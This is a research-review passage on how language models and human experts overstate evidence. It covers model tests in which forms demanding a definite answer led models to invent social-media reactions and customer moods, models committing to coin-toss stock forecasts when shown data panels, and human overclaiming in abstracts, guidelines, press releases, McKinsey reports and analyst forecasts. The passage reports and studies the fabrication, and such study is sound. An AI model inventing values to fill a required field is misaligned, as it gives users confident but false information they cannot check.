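In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) tested what models do when a form has no place for the honest answer. In one task, models had to describe how people had reacted to a social media post, given that it had 12,400 likes and 870 replies but not the text of any reply. They answered in prose, in a form where every field could be left blank or marked "insufficient evidence", or in a form that required a definite answer. The table shows how often they invented a reaction.

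| Model | Prose | Form that allows "insufficient evidence" | Form that requires an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open-weight models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

Haiku refused to fill in the strict form in all 40 trials, and Opus refused in 39 of 53. These refusals were honest, but software that expects a completed form would treat them as errors.

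The strict form could not be completed honestly, so a model had to either invent something or break the format. The figures of 100% are therefore weaker evidence against the models than they appear. GPT-5.5 never invented a reaction when the form offered "insufficient evidence" as an answer, so the form's design caused its inventions. The design does not explain the results for the open-weight models, which mostly ignored that option, or for Sonnet, which invented reactions even in prose.

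The type of field also mattered. In a second task, models completed a form about a customer's phone call that nobody had transcribed. In all 20 trials, GPT-5.5 chose a mood for the customer from a fixed menu that had no room for a reservation, but wrote in the free-text field for a quotation that none was available. When Usman supplied the transcript, GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models filled in every field correctly. In a small test with the social media posts, telling GPT-5.5 not to infer people's feelings made no difference when the form required an answer.

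A model would be in the same position if a menu for "main driver" listed only the tool, training and management. Carro and colleagues put models in that position by requiring an effectiveness rating alone. Some prompts explicitly require a made-up value. *SO-Bench* (2025), which tests how well models extract information from images, includes a prompt for required fields whose value the model cannot find. The model must enter the form's default or, in a menu without one, the first permitted value. Under that rule, a model that could not find the main driver would choose the tool because it is listed first.

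A model's adherence to the required format is also weak evidence that the contents are right. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), models that followed the required structure more than 97% of the time still got 17% to 31% of the values wrong.

### Data displays and the decision to answer

Models sometimes answer even when they are free to decline. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked 12 models whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days, which is close to a coin toss. The models could give a probability, search the web for information available so far, or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. They chose to answer in 6.5% of cases when they saw only the question, 14.8% when they also saw two past prices, and 54.0% when they saw a full panel of technical indicators. When the panel belonged to a different company, the rate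 was 3.5%.

In a second experiment, Aggarwal replaced every figure on the panel with one from another date, in a way the models could not detect. The models committed in 36.8% of cases with the swapped figures and 37.6% with the real ones, compared with 24.5% with a sparse panel. Since real indicators hardly predict short-term prices either, the models had no good reason to treat the two kinds of full panel differently. The result suggests that they were responding to a professional-looking display, regardless of the information in it. In a further test with seven models, commitment rose from 0% with no indicators to 5% with two, 32% with four and 50% with seven.

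The models' stated probabilities hardly changed, averaging 4.7 percentage points from 50% with the bare question and 7.7 with the full panel. Aggarwal concludes that the display affects the decision to answer much more than what models believe. But 55% is a fairly modest answer to a question about a coin toss. If only probabilities at least 15 points from 50% count as commitment, the rate with the full panel falls from 54.0% to 7.5%. Most of these answers were therefore weak forecasts, although they still scored worse than answering 50% every time.

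The averages also hide large differences between models. On questions about cryptocurrency, sport and the weather, GPT-5.4 committed every time with a full panel, Claude Opus 4.8 in 86% of cases, Grok 4.3 in 11% and Claude Haiku 4.5 never. Haiku had committed on 46% of the real panels in the second experiment, so a model's rate depends heavily on the questions. Three Claude models produced nearly all of the effect in that experiment, while four other models never committed and three committed almost regardless of the panel. All 12 models could read the panels, and they correctly answered nearly every question that could be answered from the figures. They rarely committed when they first had to classify whether a question was answerable.

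These questions are about chance, not causation. Nobody can find out in advance what a share price will do, but a trial can show whether a tool works, so the right response to a doubtful cause is often to propose a trial. A dashboard full of business figures might lead a model to commit to a cause in the same way, but nobody appears to have tested this. *RPCBench* offers slight support for the idea that too much data makes models less critical. Removing irrelevant details from the information that came with a flawed request made models better at spotting and handling the flaw.

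### Formats that leave no room for reasoning

Preventing a model from reasoning can make it less accurate, even though reasoning can also make it too confident. Aggarwal trained eleven versions of a small, 3-billion-parameter model to decline unpredictable questions. The versions got 89% to 99% of the answerable questions right when the prompt left space for reasoning. When the prompt required the answer inside rigid tags, they wrote almost no reasoning and got 46% to 78% right. In the seven versions that used the main training data, stated confidence with the rigid tags averaged 84%, but only 57% of the answers were correct.

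The rigid prompt also offered a web search and the other prompt did not, so the tags may not explain the whole difference. Aggarwal acknowledges that the experiments cannot fully separate the effect of the format from the effect of the choice of cases. The result may not apply to large models, or to any model that reasons privately before writing the formatted answer.

A structured format need not reduce accuracy if it includes a place for reasoning. In *When Correct Isn't Usable*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked models to solve mathematics problems in JSON, a format of labelled fields that software can read, with one field for the reasoning and another for the answer. Compared with asking the question alone, this raised accuracy on simple word problems from 84% to 96% for GPT-4o and from 80% to 88% for the small model Gemma 2 9B. On harder problems, however, the accuracy of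 another small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, fell from 69% to 48%. These figures count right answers even when the JSON was faulty. The researchers work for a company and were testing their own tool for improving such prompts, but these results come from the simple prompt they used as a baseline.

Answer options can improve calibration while almost eliminating abstention. In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) gave six models factual questions with and without four possible answers. With the options, the share of questions that GPT-4o did not attempt fell from 8% to 0.02%, its accuracy rose from 35% to 73%, and its calibration error fell from 45 percentage points to 4. One of the options was always correct, so the list gave the model useful information. A list of possible drivers may not contain the right answer. If the figures cannot settle the question, the right answer is "unknown", which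 will be missing unless the designer has included it.

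## How recommendations outrun evidence in human documents

A medical abstract doesn't have to include advice, so it can report just an association. When writers do add advice, it often assumes more about causes than their own description of the evidence does. Researchers have measured this gap in journal articles, clinical guidelines and press releases. Language models learn to write partly from documents like these, so they may have learned to do the same.

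### Findings and advice in medical abstracts

*Causal and Associational Language in Observational Health Research* (Haber, Wieten and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 1,170 articles published from 2010 to 2019, 65 from each of 18 leading medical and epidemiology journals. Each article examined one main exposure and one main outcome without a randomised trial. Two reviewers read each abstract independently, and a third used both reviews to decide the final rating.

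The reviewers looked for the sentence that linked the exposure to the outcome and for any sentence that recommended an action, not counting general calls for more research. They rated how strongly the linking sentence implied a cause and how far the recommendation depended on a causal link. Suppose a study finds fewer strokes among coffee drinkers. "Offer extra check-ups to people who drink no coffee" could be good advice whatever the reason for the association, but "drink more coffee" makes sense only if coffee prevents strokes.

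Only 400 of the abstracts, about a third, recommended anything. The table shows the ratings for those 400.

| Rating | What the rating means for a recommendation | Findings | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Appropriate without any causal relationship | 12.5% | 5.3% |
| Weak | May depend on a causal relationship | 34.5% | 19.0% |
| Moderate | Most likely depends on one | 33.5% | 42.8% |
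| Strong | Appropriate only if there is one | 19.5% | 33.0% |

The recommendation had a higher rating than the finding in 44.5% of the 400 abstracts, the same rating in 40.3% and a lower one in 15.3%. Since most abstracts gave no recommendation, the 44.5% is about 15% of all 1,170 abstracts.

The wording of a finding poorly predicted the advice that followed. If the recommendations were shuffled at random among the 400 abstracts, about 49% would be rated higher than the finding they were paired with, not much more than the actual figure. Abstracts with a recommendation also described their findings in much the same terms as abstracts without one, so the authors apparently did not exaggerate the finding to justify the advice. A reader who checked only the finding for causal language would therefore miss many of the causal claims.

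These ratings are rough. The two independent reviewers gave the linking sentence the same rating in 35% of cases. Random ratings in the same proportions would have matched in about 28%. The reviewers differed by two or more levels in 24% of cases. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.29. Alpha was 0.70 for recommendations, but that includes the many cases where both reviewers agreed that an abstract contained none.

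The reviewers disagreed about what ordinary research words mean, and carelessness is an unlikely explanation because they had training and written guidance. "Associate" was the main linking word in 46% of the abstracts, while "cause" was in only nine. Researchers often choose "associate" to avoid implying causation, yet 26 of 47 reviewers thought it carried at least some causal implication.

Random disagreement alone would not place recommendations above findings nearly three times as often as below them, so the gap is probably real. Its size is less certain, because the 44.5% figure depends on treating a "moderate" finding and a "moderate" recommendation as equally causal, although the two scales measure different things. The reviewers were also volunteers, many of them interested in causal inference, and other readers might have rated the same sentences differently.

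Recommendations based on correlational studies have become more common in education research. *How Scientific Is Educational Psychology Research?* (Brady, Griffin and colleagues, 2023) extended earlier reviews of five journals, counting a recommendation only if it implied that adopting or avoiding a practice would improve some outcome. The share of correlational articles with a recommendation rose from 41% in 2000 to 46% in 2010 and 66% in 2020, while randomised experiments fell from 33% of empirical articles to 20%. Over roughly the same years, causal wording became more common in the social science abstracts that Marginal Revolution reported on. But recommendations are not always easy to recognise, and Brady and colleagues' coders agreed on whether an article contained one only 76% of the time.

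### Diabetes guidelines and the studies they cite

Unlike researchers publishing a study, a guideline panel has to give advice. Wang and colleagues traced causal claims in four sets of diabetes guidelines from the cited studies to the guidelines' statements about the evidence, and then to the recommendations. They covered only care without drugs and used the same four-level scale as Haber's team.

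Of 83 recommendations, 29 (34.9%) needed a stronger causal claim than any of the rated statements supporting them made. Of 114 causal statements, 31 (27.2%) made a stronger causal claim than any study they cited. That number rises to 54 (47.4%) if a study must also be about the same thing as the statement to count as support.

For example, the American Diabetes Association notes in one recommendation that pre-diabetes is associated with higher cardiovascular risk, and "therefore" suggests screening for and treating modifiable risk factors. The raters judged that this depended strongly on causal evidence, since treating a risk factor helps only if changing it lowers the risk. The strongest supporting statement they had rated was that people may be at higher risk of diabetes in the years just after they quit smoking, which is a correlation and concerns diabetes rather than cardiovascular disease.

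The example also exposes a weakness in the method. Wang and colleagues rated a random sample of 300 of the 1,175 statements, so the guideline may well support this recommendation in a sentence they did not rate, and the figure of 34.9% could be too high. The jumps were also most common among recommendations that needed only a little causal evidence. Of these, 13 of 19 lacked it, compared with 6 of the 24 that needed strong evidence.

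Some jumps improve on the source. One guideline stated that more smokers quit when diabetes education clinics offered them help. The cited study said only that the programme "was associated with" a much better chance of quitting, so the raters recorded a jump. But the study was a randomised trial, which arguably makes the guideline's causal wording more accurate. Only 15 of the 191 cited studies were observational.

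Wang and colleagues call a jump safe if good reasoning supports it and dangerous if it does not, and they acknowledge that wording alone cannot separate the two. Several individually weak studies may together justify a firm conclusion, which could explain up to half of the jumps in recommendations and a quarter of those in statements. But the researchers also found guidelines that set a weight-loss target of 5% to 7%, although the cited research showed only that losing weight reduces diabetes, not how much weight is best to lose. A patient could reasonably assume that someone had tested that range against others.

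In the studies the guidelines cited, more than 90% of the recommendations either had enough support from the study's own conclusions or needed none, compared with about 56% in Haber's abstracts. This may be because many of the cited studies were trials, which let researchers state a causal conclusion openly before they give advice. Neither team rated the certainty of the evidence, as panels do under GRADE, so neither could determine how many recommendations were discordant.

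### Press releases

A press release and a journal article describe the same study to different audiences. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 health-related press releases from 20 leading British universities with the articles behind them. They rated advice on four levels: none, implicit, explicit but addressed to someone else (such as doctors), and explicit advice to the reader. They rated causal claims on a seven-level scale, whose upper levels run from "drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" through "linked to", "might increase" and "can increase" to "drinking wine increases cancer risk". They counted a press release as exaggerated if it ranked higher on the scale than the article.

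Two later studies used nearly the same method. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) examined press releases from medical and scientific journals. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) examined newer press releases from the same universities.

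| Press releases | Stronger advice than the article | Stronger causal claim than the article |
|---|---|---|
| Universities, 2011 | 40% of 213 | 33% of 182 |
| Journals, 2011 | 23% of 247 | 21% of 164 |
| Universities, 2014 and 2015 | 51% of 74 | 27% of 154 |

The advice column leaves out studies that led to no advice anywhere, and the causal column covers only correlational research.

The results for advice are less reliable than those for causal claims. In the 2011 university sample, news stories exaggerated advice much more often when the press release had done so (58% against 17%). This link disappeared in the newer sample (49% against 60%), and Bratton and colleagues suspect that their definition of exaggerated advice was the problem. If a study links chocolate to better health and the press officer adds a warning not to eat too much of it, this counts as exaggeration under their definition.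 Advice to doctors may also have to become advice to patients when the readers change. The link remained for causal claims, which news stories exaggerated 82% of the time when the press release had and 16% when it had not.

Later research found that people do not consistently take "might increase" as a stronger claim than "is associated with", although the causal scale separates the two. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, therefore counted only "can cause" and direct causal claims. Under a similar definition, the rate of causal overstatement for 2011 falls from 33% to 19%.

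Using this narrower definition, Bratton and colleagues checked whether the publicity around the original study, published in December 2014, had changed how often press releases overstated causes. The rate fell from 28% of press releases in the first half of 2014 to 13% in the first half of 2015. They say the fall could be partly or wholly due to chance. The comparison rests on only 98 press releases, and the 2014 rate may have been unusually high, given the 19% for 2011. *Measuring Correlation-to-Causation Exaggeration in Press Releases* (Yu, 2020) also reports a decline, but a slight one over ten years. Even if the publicity had no effect, the 13% rate shows that press officers can write short, appealing texts without often overstating causes.

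The method also misses overclaims that began in the journal article. Bratton's team estimated that about 40% of the correlational articles in their initial sample already made a causal claim. They excluded these articles because a press release that repeats such a claim adds no exaggeration of its own.

### Overclaiming or a hidden causal aim

Writers may lower their standards when they turn from findings to advice. Or they may have been interested in causes all along but avoided saying so until their advice made it obvious.

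Journals give researchers a reason to hide a causal aim. Reinhammar and Waernbaum note that *JAMA* allows causal language only for randomised trials and the *New England Journal of Medicine* does not allow it in observational studies. A researcher who uses an observational study to find out whether a treatment works must then write about an association. According to *Discover*, the psychologists Grosz, Rohrer and Thoemmes compare this to a taboo on sex or drugs. They argue that researchers still draw causal conclusions, but that the taboo makes them do it less openly and less well.

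Haber's reviewers found many signs of such hidden aims in the 390 articles they read in full. About 80% discussed how the exposure might affect the outcome, and 35% adjusted for ten or more variables, yet fewer than 4% presented a formal causal model. The reviewers also read 105 randomised trials for comparison and found that "associate" was the most common linking word even in these, although a randomised design can justify a causal claim.

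Olarte Parra, Bertizzolo and colleagues (2021), in *Consistency of causal claims in observational studies*, examined 60 studies that the *BMJ* published in 2018. Nineteen had no causal language in the abstract, but the full text of 11 of those suggested a causal aim. They also compared some published abstracts with the versions first submitted. One submitted abstract described the aim as evaluating the "impact" of an intervention. The published version used the word "association" instead, but it still reported the adjusted estimates and matched comparisons that researchers use to isolate an effect.

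However, careful wording does not always hide a causal belief. Three of the 60 abstracts stated a causal aim but reported only an association because the authors worried that confounding remained. Some abstracts described only associations but still ended by recommending prevention strategies.

The best evidence that writers knowingly overclaim comes from press releases. Scientists usually help to draft them and approve them before publication. In a preliminary survey by Sumner and colleagues, a surprising number of scientists said their own press releases went further than they thought the science justified. Those scientists did not believe the stronger claims, so hidden beliefs cannot explain why the press releases made them.

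Unstated causal aims probably explain much of the gap in journal articles, and overclaiming probably explains more of it in press releases. But having a causal aim doesn't justify the advice or make it any better for patients, because a researcher who sets out to measure an effect may adjust for ten confounders and miss an eleventh. Leaving the aim unstated also makes the error harder to catch, since reviewers rarely challenge unstated assumptions. Haber and colleagues therefore want authors to state causal questions openly rather than avoid causal words.

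Some of the mismatches may not be errors. An action can be worth recommending even if it has only a small chance of working, as with the manager's $100,000 tool. Haber's scale would still rate that recommendation as strongly causal, so a paper that also described its evidence cautiously would show a mismatch.

Researchers could separate these explanations by asking authors, before they write anything, how likely they think it is that the exposure affects the outcome. If the estimates were high and matched the advice, the authors would have held a causal belief that they left out of their careful wording. If the estimates were low, and weighing the costs and benefits did not justify acting on a small chance, the advice would have overstated what the authors believed.

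### Whether models learned the pattern from human texts

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a large collection of text, which probably includes many abstracts, guidelines, press releases and news stories. In such texts, a sentence with "was associated with" may soon be followed by one with "clinicians should". To predict them well, a model has to learn this sequence, and also that writers express doubt in some kinds of document and leave it out of others. The model may then answer an academic question in the style of a journal article, with confounders and limitations, and a request for a plan in the style of a business memo. That alone could produce the contrast Okumura found, even if the model assesses the evidence the same way in both cases.

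Human documents contain this pattern, but it is only a hypothesis that models learned it from them. Models could also have learned it in later training, in which developers reward answers that people prefer, or they could simply be following instructions, since a user who asks for a plan has not asked for doubts. The documents in these studies are also mostly medical, while Okumura's scenarios were about AI in business.

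Simple imitation does not easily explain one earlier result. In Peters and Chin-Yee's comparison, the models generalised far more often than medical experts who summarised the same articles. The models were therefore not imitating these experts, though they could have been imitating less careful writers.

Researchers could test the hypothesis in at least three ways:

- **Compare a model before and after chat training.** Both versions would continue a memo that gives the success rates of the 200 firms and breaks off at the heading "Recommendations". If the earlier version assumed just as often that the tool works, learning from text would be enough to explain the overclaiming. If only the later version did, chat training would be the more likely source.
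- **Vary the kind of document.** From the abstracts that Carro and colleagues used, researchers could request a journal conclusion, a guideline recommendation and a press release as well as a headline. Imitation predicts that models would overclaim most in the kinds of document where people do.
- **Change the training text.** Researchers could train two small models on the same collection, after rewriting the recommendations in one copy to match the strength of the findings. If the model trained on that copy overclaimed less when it gave advice on new subjects, the training text would be at least part of the cause.

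The third test would be the most expensive and the most convincing, because it is the only one that intervenes on the supposed cause.

Haber's 44.5% can't be compared directly with the 1 cautious answer in 200 that Okumura's models gave to five of the advisory prompts, so the two figures don't show that people are more careful than models. Haber's figure comes from comparing two sentences in the same abstract, while Okumura's score depends on whether an answer names a specific reason for doubt. Haber's scale would show no mismatch for an abstract that says a drug prevents strokes and recommends prescribing it, even if both sentences were unjustified. An abstract that reports an association, names no confounder and gives no advice would fail Okumura's test without overclaiming anything. The people who wrote the abstracts also had data to work from, whereas the five prompts contained none.

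A fair comparison would give people and models the same task. Haber's team has published its data, so researchers could remove the recommendations from the 400 abstracts, ask models to write new ones, and have raters judge both sets without knowing which ones people wrote. Okumura recommends using several judge models and several human evaluators. A single judge would not be enough, because trained reviewers agreed on barely a third of linking sentences.

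## Overconfidence among consultants, forecasters and analysts

Consultants, forecasters and analysts sell their judgement to people who will act on it, and researchers have spent decades measuring how reliable that judgement is. Most of these studies score predictions and very few score causal claims, so they provide better evidence about experts' confidence in general than about causal overclaiming.

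### Three kinds of overconfidence

Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, separate three errors that other researchers had called by the same name:

- Overestimation is believing that you performed better than you did. A consultant might think that 90% of their past projects worked when only 60% did.
- Overplacement is ranking yourself too high compared with other people, as when half the consultants at a firm believe they are in its top tenth.
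- Overprecision is being too sure that a belief is accurate. A consultant might predict that a tool will save 9 to 11 hours a week when the evidence allows anything from 0 to 20.

These errors do not always go together. On difficult tasks, people tend to overestimate their own performance but wrongly believe they did worse than others. On easy tasks, they do the reverse.

Causal overclaiming is most like overprecision. Soll, Palley and colleagues report in *Overconfidence in probability distributions* that when people give a range they are 90% sure contains the true value, it does so as little as 50% of the time. Someone who treats the 24-point gap among the 200 firms as the tool's effect has also ruled out too many possible effects, including the true one, which is zero.

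Adding a margin of error does not fix this, so an adviser can report the statistics correctly and still overclaim. The usual 95% interval for that gap runs from about 11 to 37 points. It accounts for luck in which firms succeeded, but not for the fact that well-run firms are the ones that buy the tool. With 2,000 firms in the same proportions, the interval would narrow to between 20 and 28 points and be even further from the true effect.

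### McKinsey's reports on diversity and profit

The consulting firm McKinsey has published four reports on whether companies with more diverse leaders make more money. The first, *Diversity Matters* (Hunt, Layton and Prince, 2015), covers 366 public companies in Britain and the Americas and ranks the companies by the ethnic diversity of their leaders. In the most diverse quarter, 58% had profits above the median for their industry and country, compared with 43% in the least diverse quarter.

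McKinsey presents this gap of 15 percentage points as a 35% higher likelihood, because 58 is 35% more than 43. Readers can easily mistake such a figure for extra profit. Even a critical article, Bernstein's *That Diversity Means Profits Mantra Doesn't Fare Well Under Scrutiny* (2021), describes companies as 36% more profitable, based on a similar figure from the 2020 report.

The executive summary of the 2015 report calls the relationship "a correlation, not a causal link". It then gives reasons why diversity might raise profits, such as better recruitment and better decisions, and the same page ends with advice to companies that "it is better to invest now". This makes financial sense only if diversity raises profits, which the comparison of companies did not test.

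McKinsey's *Diversity Matters Even More* (2023) has the same structure on a larger scale. It covers 1,265 companies, reports a 39% higher likelihood of financial outperformance for both gender and ethnic diversity, lists five strategies and urges companies to invest more in diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Near the end, McKinsey writes that it is "not asserting causal links", but a few sentences later it describes DEI as "a lever to pull", which implies causation. McKinsey also acknowledges that profitable companies may have more money to spend on attracting diverse staff, but considers this unlikely because, in its experience, most companies attempt a major change only in a crisis.

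By Okumura's scoring, the full report would count as cautious because it names reverse causation as a specific alternative. But the main text of McKinsey's web summary includes the 39% figures and the five strategies without that caveat.

### The attempted replication and McKinsey's reply

Green and Hand (2024) tried to check the finding on ethnic diversity in *McKinsey’s Diversity Matters/Delivers/Wins Results Revisited*. McKinsey would not share its data or even the companies' names, so they applied its method to the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. One of the two researchers judged the ethnicity of 6,931 executives from photographs and names, much as McKinsey's researchers did. The table shows the share of companies with profit margins above their industry's median.

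| Sample | Most diverse quarter | Least diverse quarter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey 2015, all regions | 58% | 43% | 15 |
| McKinsey 2015, United States and Canada | 61% | 41% | 20 |
| Green and Hand, eight ethnic groups | 54.0% | 51.2% | 2.8 |
| Green and Hand, five ethnic groups | 51.3% | 52.5% | −1.2 |

Chance could easily produce a gap of 2.8 points (p = 0.65). Green and Hand also tried other measures of performance, such as sales growth and shareholder returns. Of their 40 tests, 37 showed no significant relationship, one showed a positive relationship and two showed a negative one.

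This is weaker evidence against McKinsey than it may seem. With this many companies in each quarter, the 95% interval around the 2.8 points runs from about −10 to +15, which excludes a gap of 20 points but not a smaller one. McKinsey's 20 points came from only about 47 companies in each quarter, so its interval runs from about 0 to 40. The difference between the two results could be due to chance. The comparison mainly shows how imprecise McKinsey's American figure was.

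The order of events is a more serious problem. McKinsey's 2015 report used profits from 2010 to 2013 and the leaders in place in 2014. Green and Hand conclude that this tests whether profit affects diversity, while McKinsey's advice assumes that diversity affects profit. The test can't support the advice, but it doesn't establish the reverse effect either. Executive teams change slowly, so the 2014 leaders may closely resemble those of 2010, and good management could lead to both profit and diversity. In Chicago Booth's *Do Diverse Leadership Teams Produce Better Performance?*, Green also makes a causal claim based on a correlation, explaining that McKinsey's more profitable firms "made the time to become more diverse".

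Green, Hand and Sekou Bermiss later measured diversity first and performance over the following year. Fewer than 5% of their 270 tests were significant, about as many as chance would produce. Measuring diversity first is the right order for testing whether it affects performance, but they did not assign diversity at random, and a year may be too short for any effect to appear.

McKinsey has replied at least twice. In 2021 a spokesperson told Bernstein that the two academics had defined diversity differently and used a simpler analysis and a smaller, purely American data set, but had still found "directionally similar" results. Their data set was smaller overall, but it had more American companies: 497 from the American index, compared with 322 in McKinsey's 2020 report. Their results were in the same direction as McKinsey's when they used eight ethnic groups, but in the opposite direction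 when they used five.

In a later statement to Chicago Booth, McKinsey stood by its findings and said it had always been clear that they showed correlation, not causation. Its reports do include that caveat, but the statement doesn't explain the advice, or why Vivian Hunt, who co-wrote all four reports, said publicly that diversity was "driving real business results". Bermiss points out that diversity has benefits unrelated to profit. A company could pursue those without assuming that diversity affects its margins.

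One dispute cannot show how consultants usually behave. Nobody seems to have compared the advice with the evidence in a large sample of consultants' reports, as Haber's team did with medical abstracts. Such a study would be difficult because consultants write much of their advice for private clients.

### The halo effect

In *The Halo Effect* (2007), Phil Rosenzweig, a professor of management, described a further weakness in many explanations of business success. Knowing that a company is successful leads people to rate its strategy, culture and leaders more highly. They then cite the good strategy and culture as the causes of the success. In one of his examples, journalists praised Cisco, which makes network equipment, for listening to customers and choosing its takeovers well during the dot-com boom. After its share price collapsed, they criticised it on the same points, although the company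 had changed much less than its share price.

Rosenzweig also drew on an experiment that Barry Staw published in 1975. Groups forecast a company's finances, and Staw then told some groups, chosen at random, that they had done well and others that they had done badly. People told they had done well rated their group as more cohesive and better at communicating. Because the feedback was random, real differences in teamwork cannot explain the ratings.

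The halo effect could ruin the adjustment that worked for the 200 firms, because that adjustment depends on knowing which firms are well run. Suppose the analyst gets these ratings from someone who already knows the results and, in the extreme case, rates every successful firm as well run and every failed firm as badly run. All the firms in each group then have the same outcome, so the adjusted effect of the tool is zero however well it works. The halo effect can therefore make good management look like the cause of success and also hide a real cause, such as the tool.

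The halo effect is a poor explanation of McKinsey's association, because a company's profits are less likely to distort a count of its executives' ethnic backgrounds. McKinsey's five strategies are more prone to this kind of error because they came from interviews with companies that already led on diversity. Such interviews cannot show which habits made the difference, since companies that made no progress may have had the same ones.

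### Incredible certitude in policy analysis

The economist Charles Manski uses the phrase "incredible certitude" for exact predictions that rest on assumptions nobody has good reason to believe. *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011) gives an example from the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what proposed laws would cost the US government. In March 2010 the office predicted that President Obama's health reform would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. That figure compares a future with the law to a future without it, so it depends on how employers, insurers and patients would react. The office published no range around it, and journalists mostly reported it as a fact.

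Manski attributes this to convention rather than poor analysis. The office's staff knew that the figure was uncertain, but Congress expected a single number, which left the staff no way to report that the evidence was insufficient.

Manski proposes that analysts report bounds. They should start with the range of effects that the data allow without any assumptions, then add assumptions one at a time and show how each one narrows the range. For the 200 firms, ignoring sampling error, the method gives these results:

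| Assumptions | Possible effect of the tool on the success rate |
|---|---|
| None | −38 to +62 points |
| The tool never makes a firm fail | 0 to +62 points |
| The tool never makes a firm fail, and adopters would do at least as well as the others if every firm had the tool or none did | 0 to +24 points |

The tool's effect would be at the top of the first range if all 100 non-adopters would have succeeded with the tool and all 100 adopters would have failed without it. The tool would then have raised the number of successes from 0 to 62 among adopters and from 38 to 100 among non-adopters. The effect would be at the bottom of the range if every adopter would have succeeded without the tool and every non-adopter would have failed with it.

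The ends of the last range match the two earlier explanations of these figures: 0 if the tool does nothing, and 24 points if it makes firms well run. Without learning more about the firms, a consultant could report only that the effect is somewhere between the two. Even that relies on two assumptions that a client might dispute, but the client can at least see them.

A practical drawback of bounds is that they can leave the decision open. If the tool must add 30 points to pay for itself, the last range is enough to reject it. If it only needs to add 10, the client still has to decide how to act under uncertainty, perhaps by running a pilot.

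### One analyst, two answers

Stock analysts regularly forecast a company's earnings and also recommend buying, holding or selling its shares. Their recommendations tend to be too positive, either because analysts are sincerely too optimistic or because they distort their advice to win business. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2014), in *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, separated these explanations by comparing recommendations and forecasts that the same analyst issued together.

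An analyst who sincerely believes too much in a stock should be overoptimistic in both recommendations and forecasts. One who distorts advice on purpose has a reason to inflate the recommendation, because it persuades small investors to buy, but has less reason to inflate the forecast. Company managers may even prefer a low forecast, which is easier to beat. Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that a large share of analysts combined overly positive recommendations with less optimistic forecasts, and that this was more common among analysts with stronger incentives to distort.

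In an earlier version of the paper, Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007) reported that small traders follow the recommendations but not the forecasts. The exaggeration therefore appeared in the recommendations, which less expert readers act on.

The same person gave both answers at the same time, so a difference in knowledge cannot explain the gap. The format and its audience can change how optimistic an expert sounds. Similarly, Okumura's models named confounders when asked to assess evidence but rarely did when asked for a plan. The gap may also partly reflect the fact that a recommendation and a forecast are different claims, since an analyst may sincerely expect modest earnings and still think the shares are cheap. That difference does not explain the link with incentives, which is the best evidence that some of the distortion was deliberate.

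The practice also seems to help analysts' careers. *The cost of speaking in two tongues* (Li and Xing, 2019) found that analysts who do this make less accurate forecasts for the companies concerned, but that it helps them keep their jobs and avoid demotion.

### Political experts and intelligence analysts

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock compared political experts' forecasts, collected over many years, with what happened. The experts did better than undergraduates but were overconfident, and more experience did not make them more accurate. The best forecasters were what Tetlock called foxes, who combine many ideas, unlike hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything. Even the foxes did much worse than good statistical models. When events proved them wrong, many experts argued that they had been nearly right or that only their timing was off.

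Canadian intelligence analysts did far better. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 analysts wrote for the Canadian government between 2005 and 2011. The analysts covered the Middle East and Africa and gave each forecast a probability, such as a 10% chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months. Two experts from outside the analysts' division recorded the outcomes.

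In 94% of cases, the analysts gave a probability above 50% to an event that happened or below 50% to one that didn't. Their forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best of Tetlock's experts. Their probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 13 percentage points, mostly because they were underconfident. Replacing "75%" with "90%", and making similar changes along the rest of the scale, would have reduced this error to less than 5 points. The analysts were most underconfident about the questions that were hardest and mattered most to policymakers.

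Mandel and Barnes excluded about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because their outcomes were ambiguous. They also excluded forecasts that used words such as "could" or "might" without a number. Including either group would have made little difference to the average squared error, which was 0.074 without them and would have been at most 0.097 with either one included. Always answering 50% would give an error of 0.25.

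The analysts may have had easier questions than Tetlock's experts, since they wrote their own forecasts. The Canadian magazine Policy Options points out that it is difficult to be overconfident when you are right most of the time. But easy questions cannot explain why the analysts were more underconfident about harder questions. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, again found good calibration and underconfidence in 2,013 forecasts that used words such as "likely". It found no sign that easy topics were the main reason.

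These results are good evidence that experts can avoid overconfidence, but they do not show that the analysts were careful about causes. Of the 3,881 judgements in the reports, a quarter were explanations of why something had happened, and another 15% were conditional, such as "if X happens, then Y is likely". Mandel and Barnes did not score either kind, although advice depends on conditional judgements, such as what will happen if the firm buys the tool.

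A forecast that comes true can still contain an untested causal claim. One of the analysts' forecasts gave a 90% chance that intense distrust would prevent a country and a group from forming a stronger alliance. The coders could check whether the alliance formed, but that alone couldn't show whether distrust had prevented it.

### What accountability and feedback contribute

Mandel and Barnes suggest that accountability made the analysts cautious. The analysts had to defend each forecast to a manager and to sceptical readers in government, while the experts in Tetlock's study knew their answers would stay anonymous. Earlier experiments found that accountability reduces overconfidence when people predict others' personalities. But Mandel and Barnes's Canadian study had no comparison group of less accountable analysts, so it did not test this explanation.

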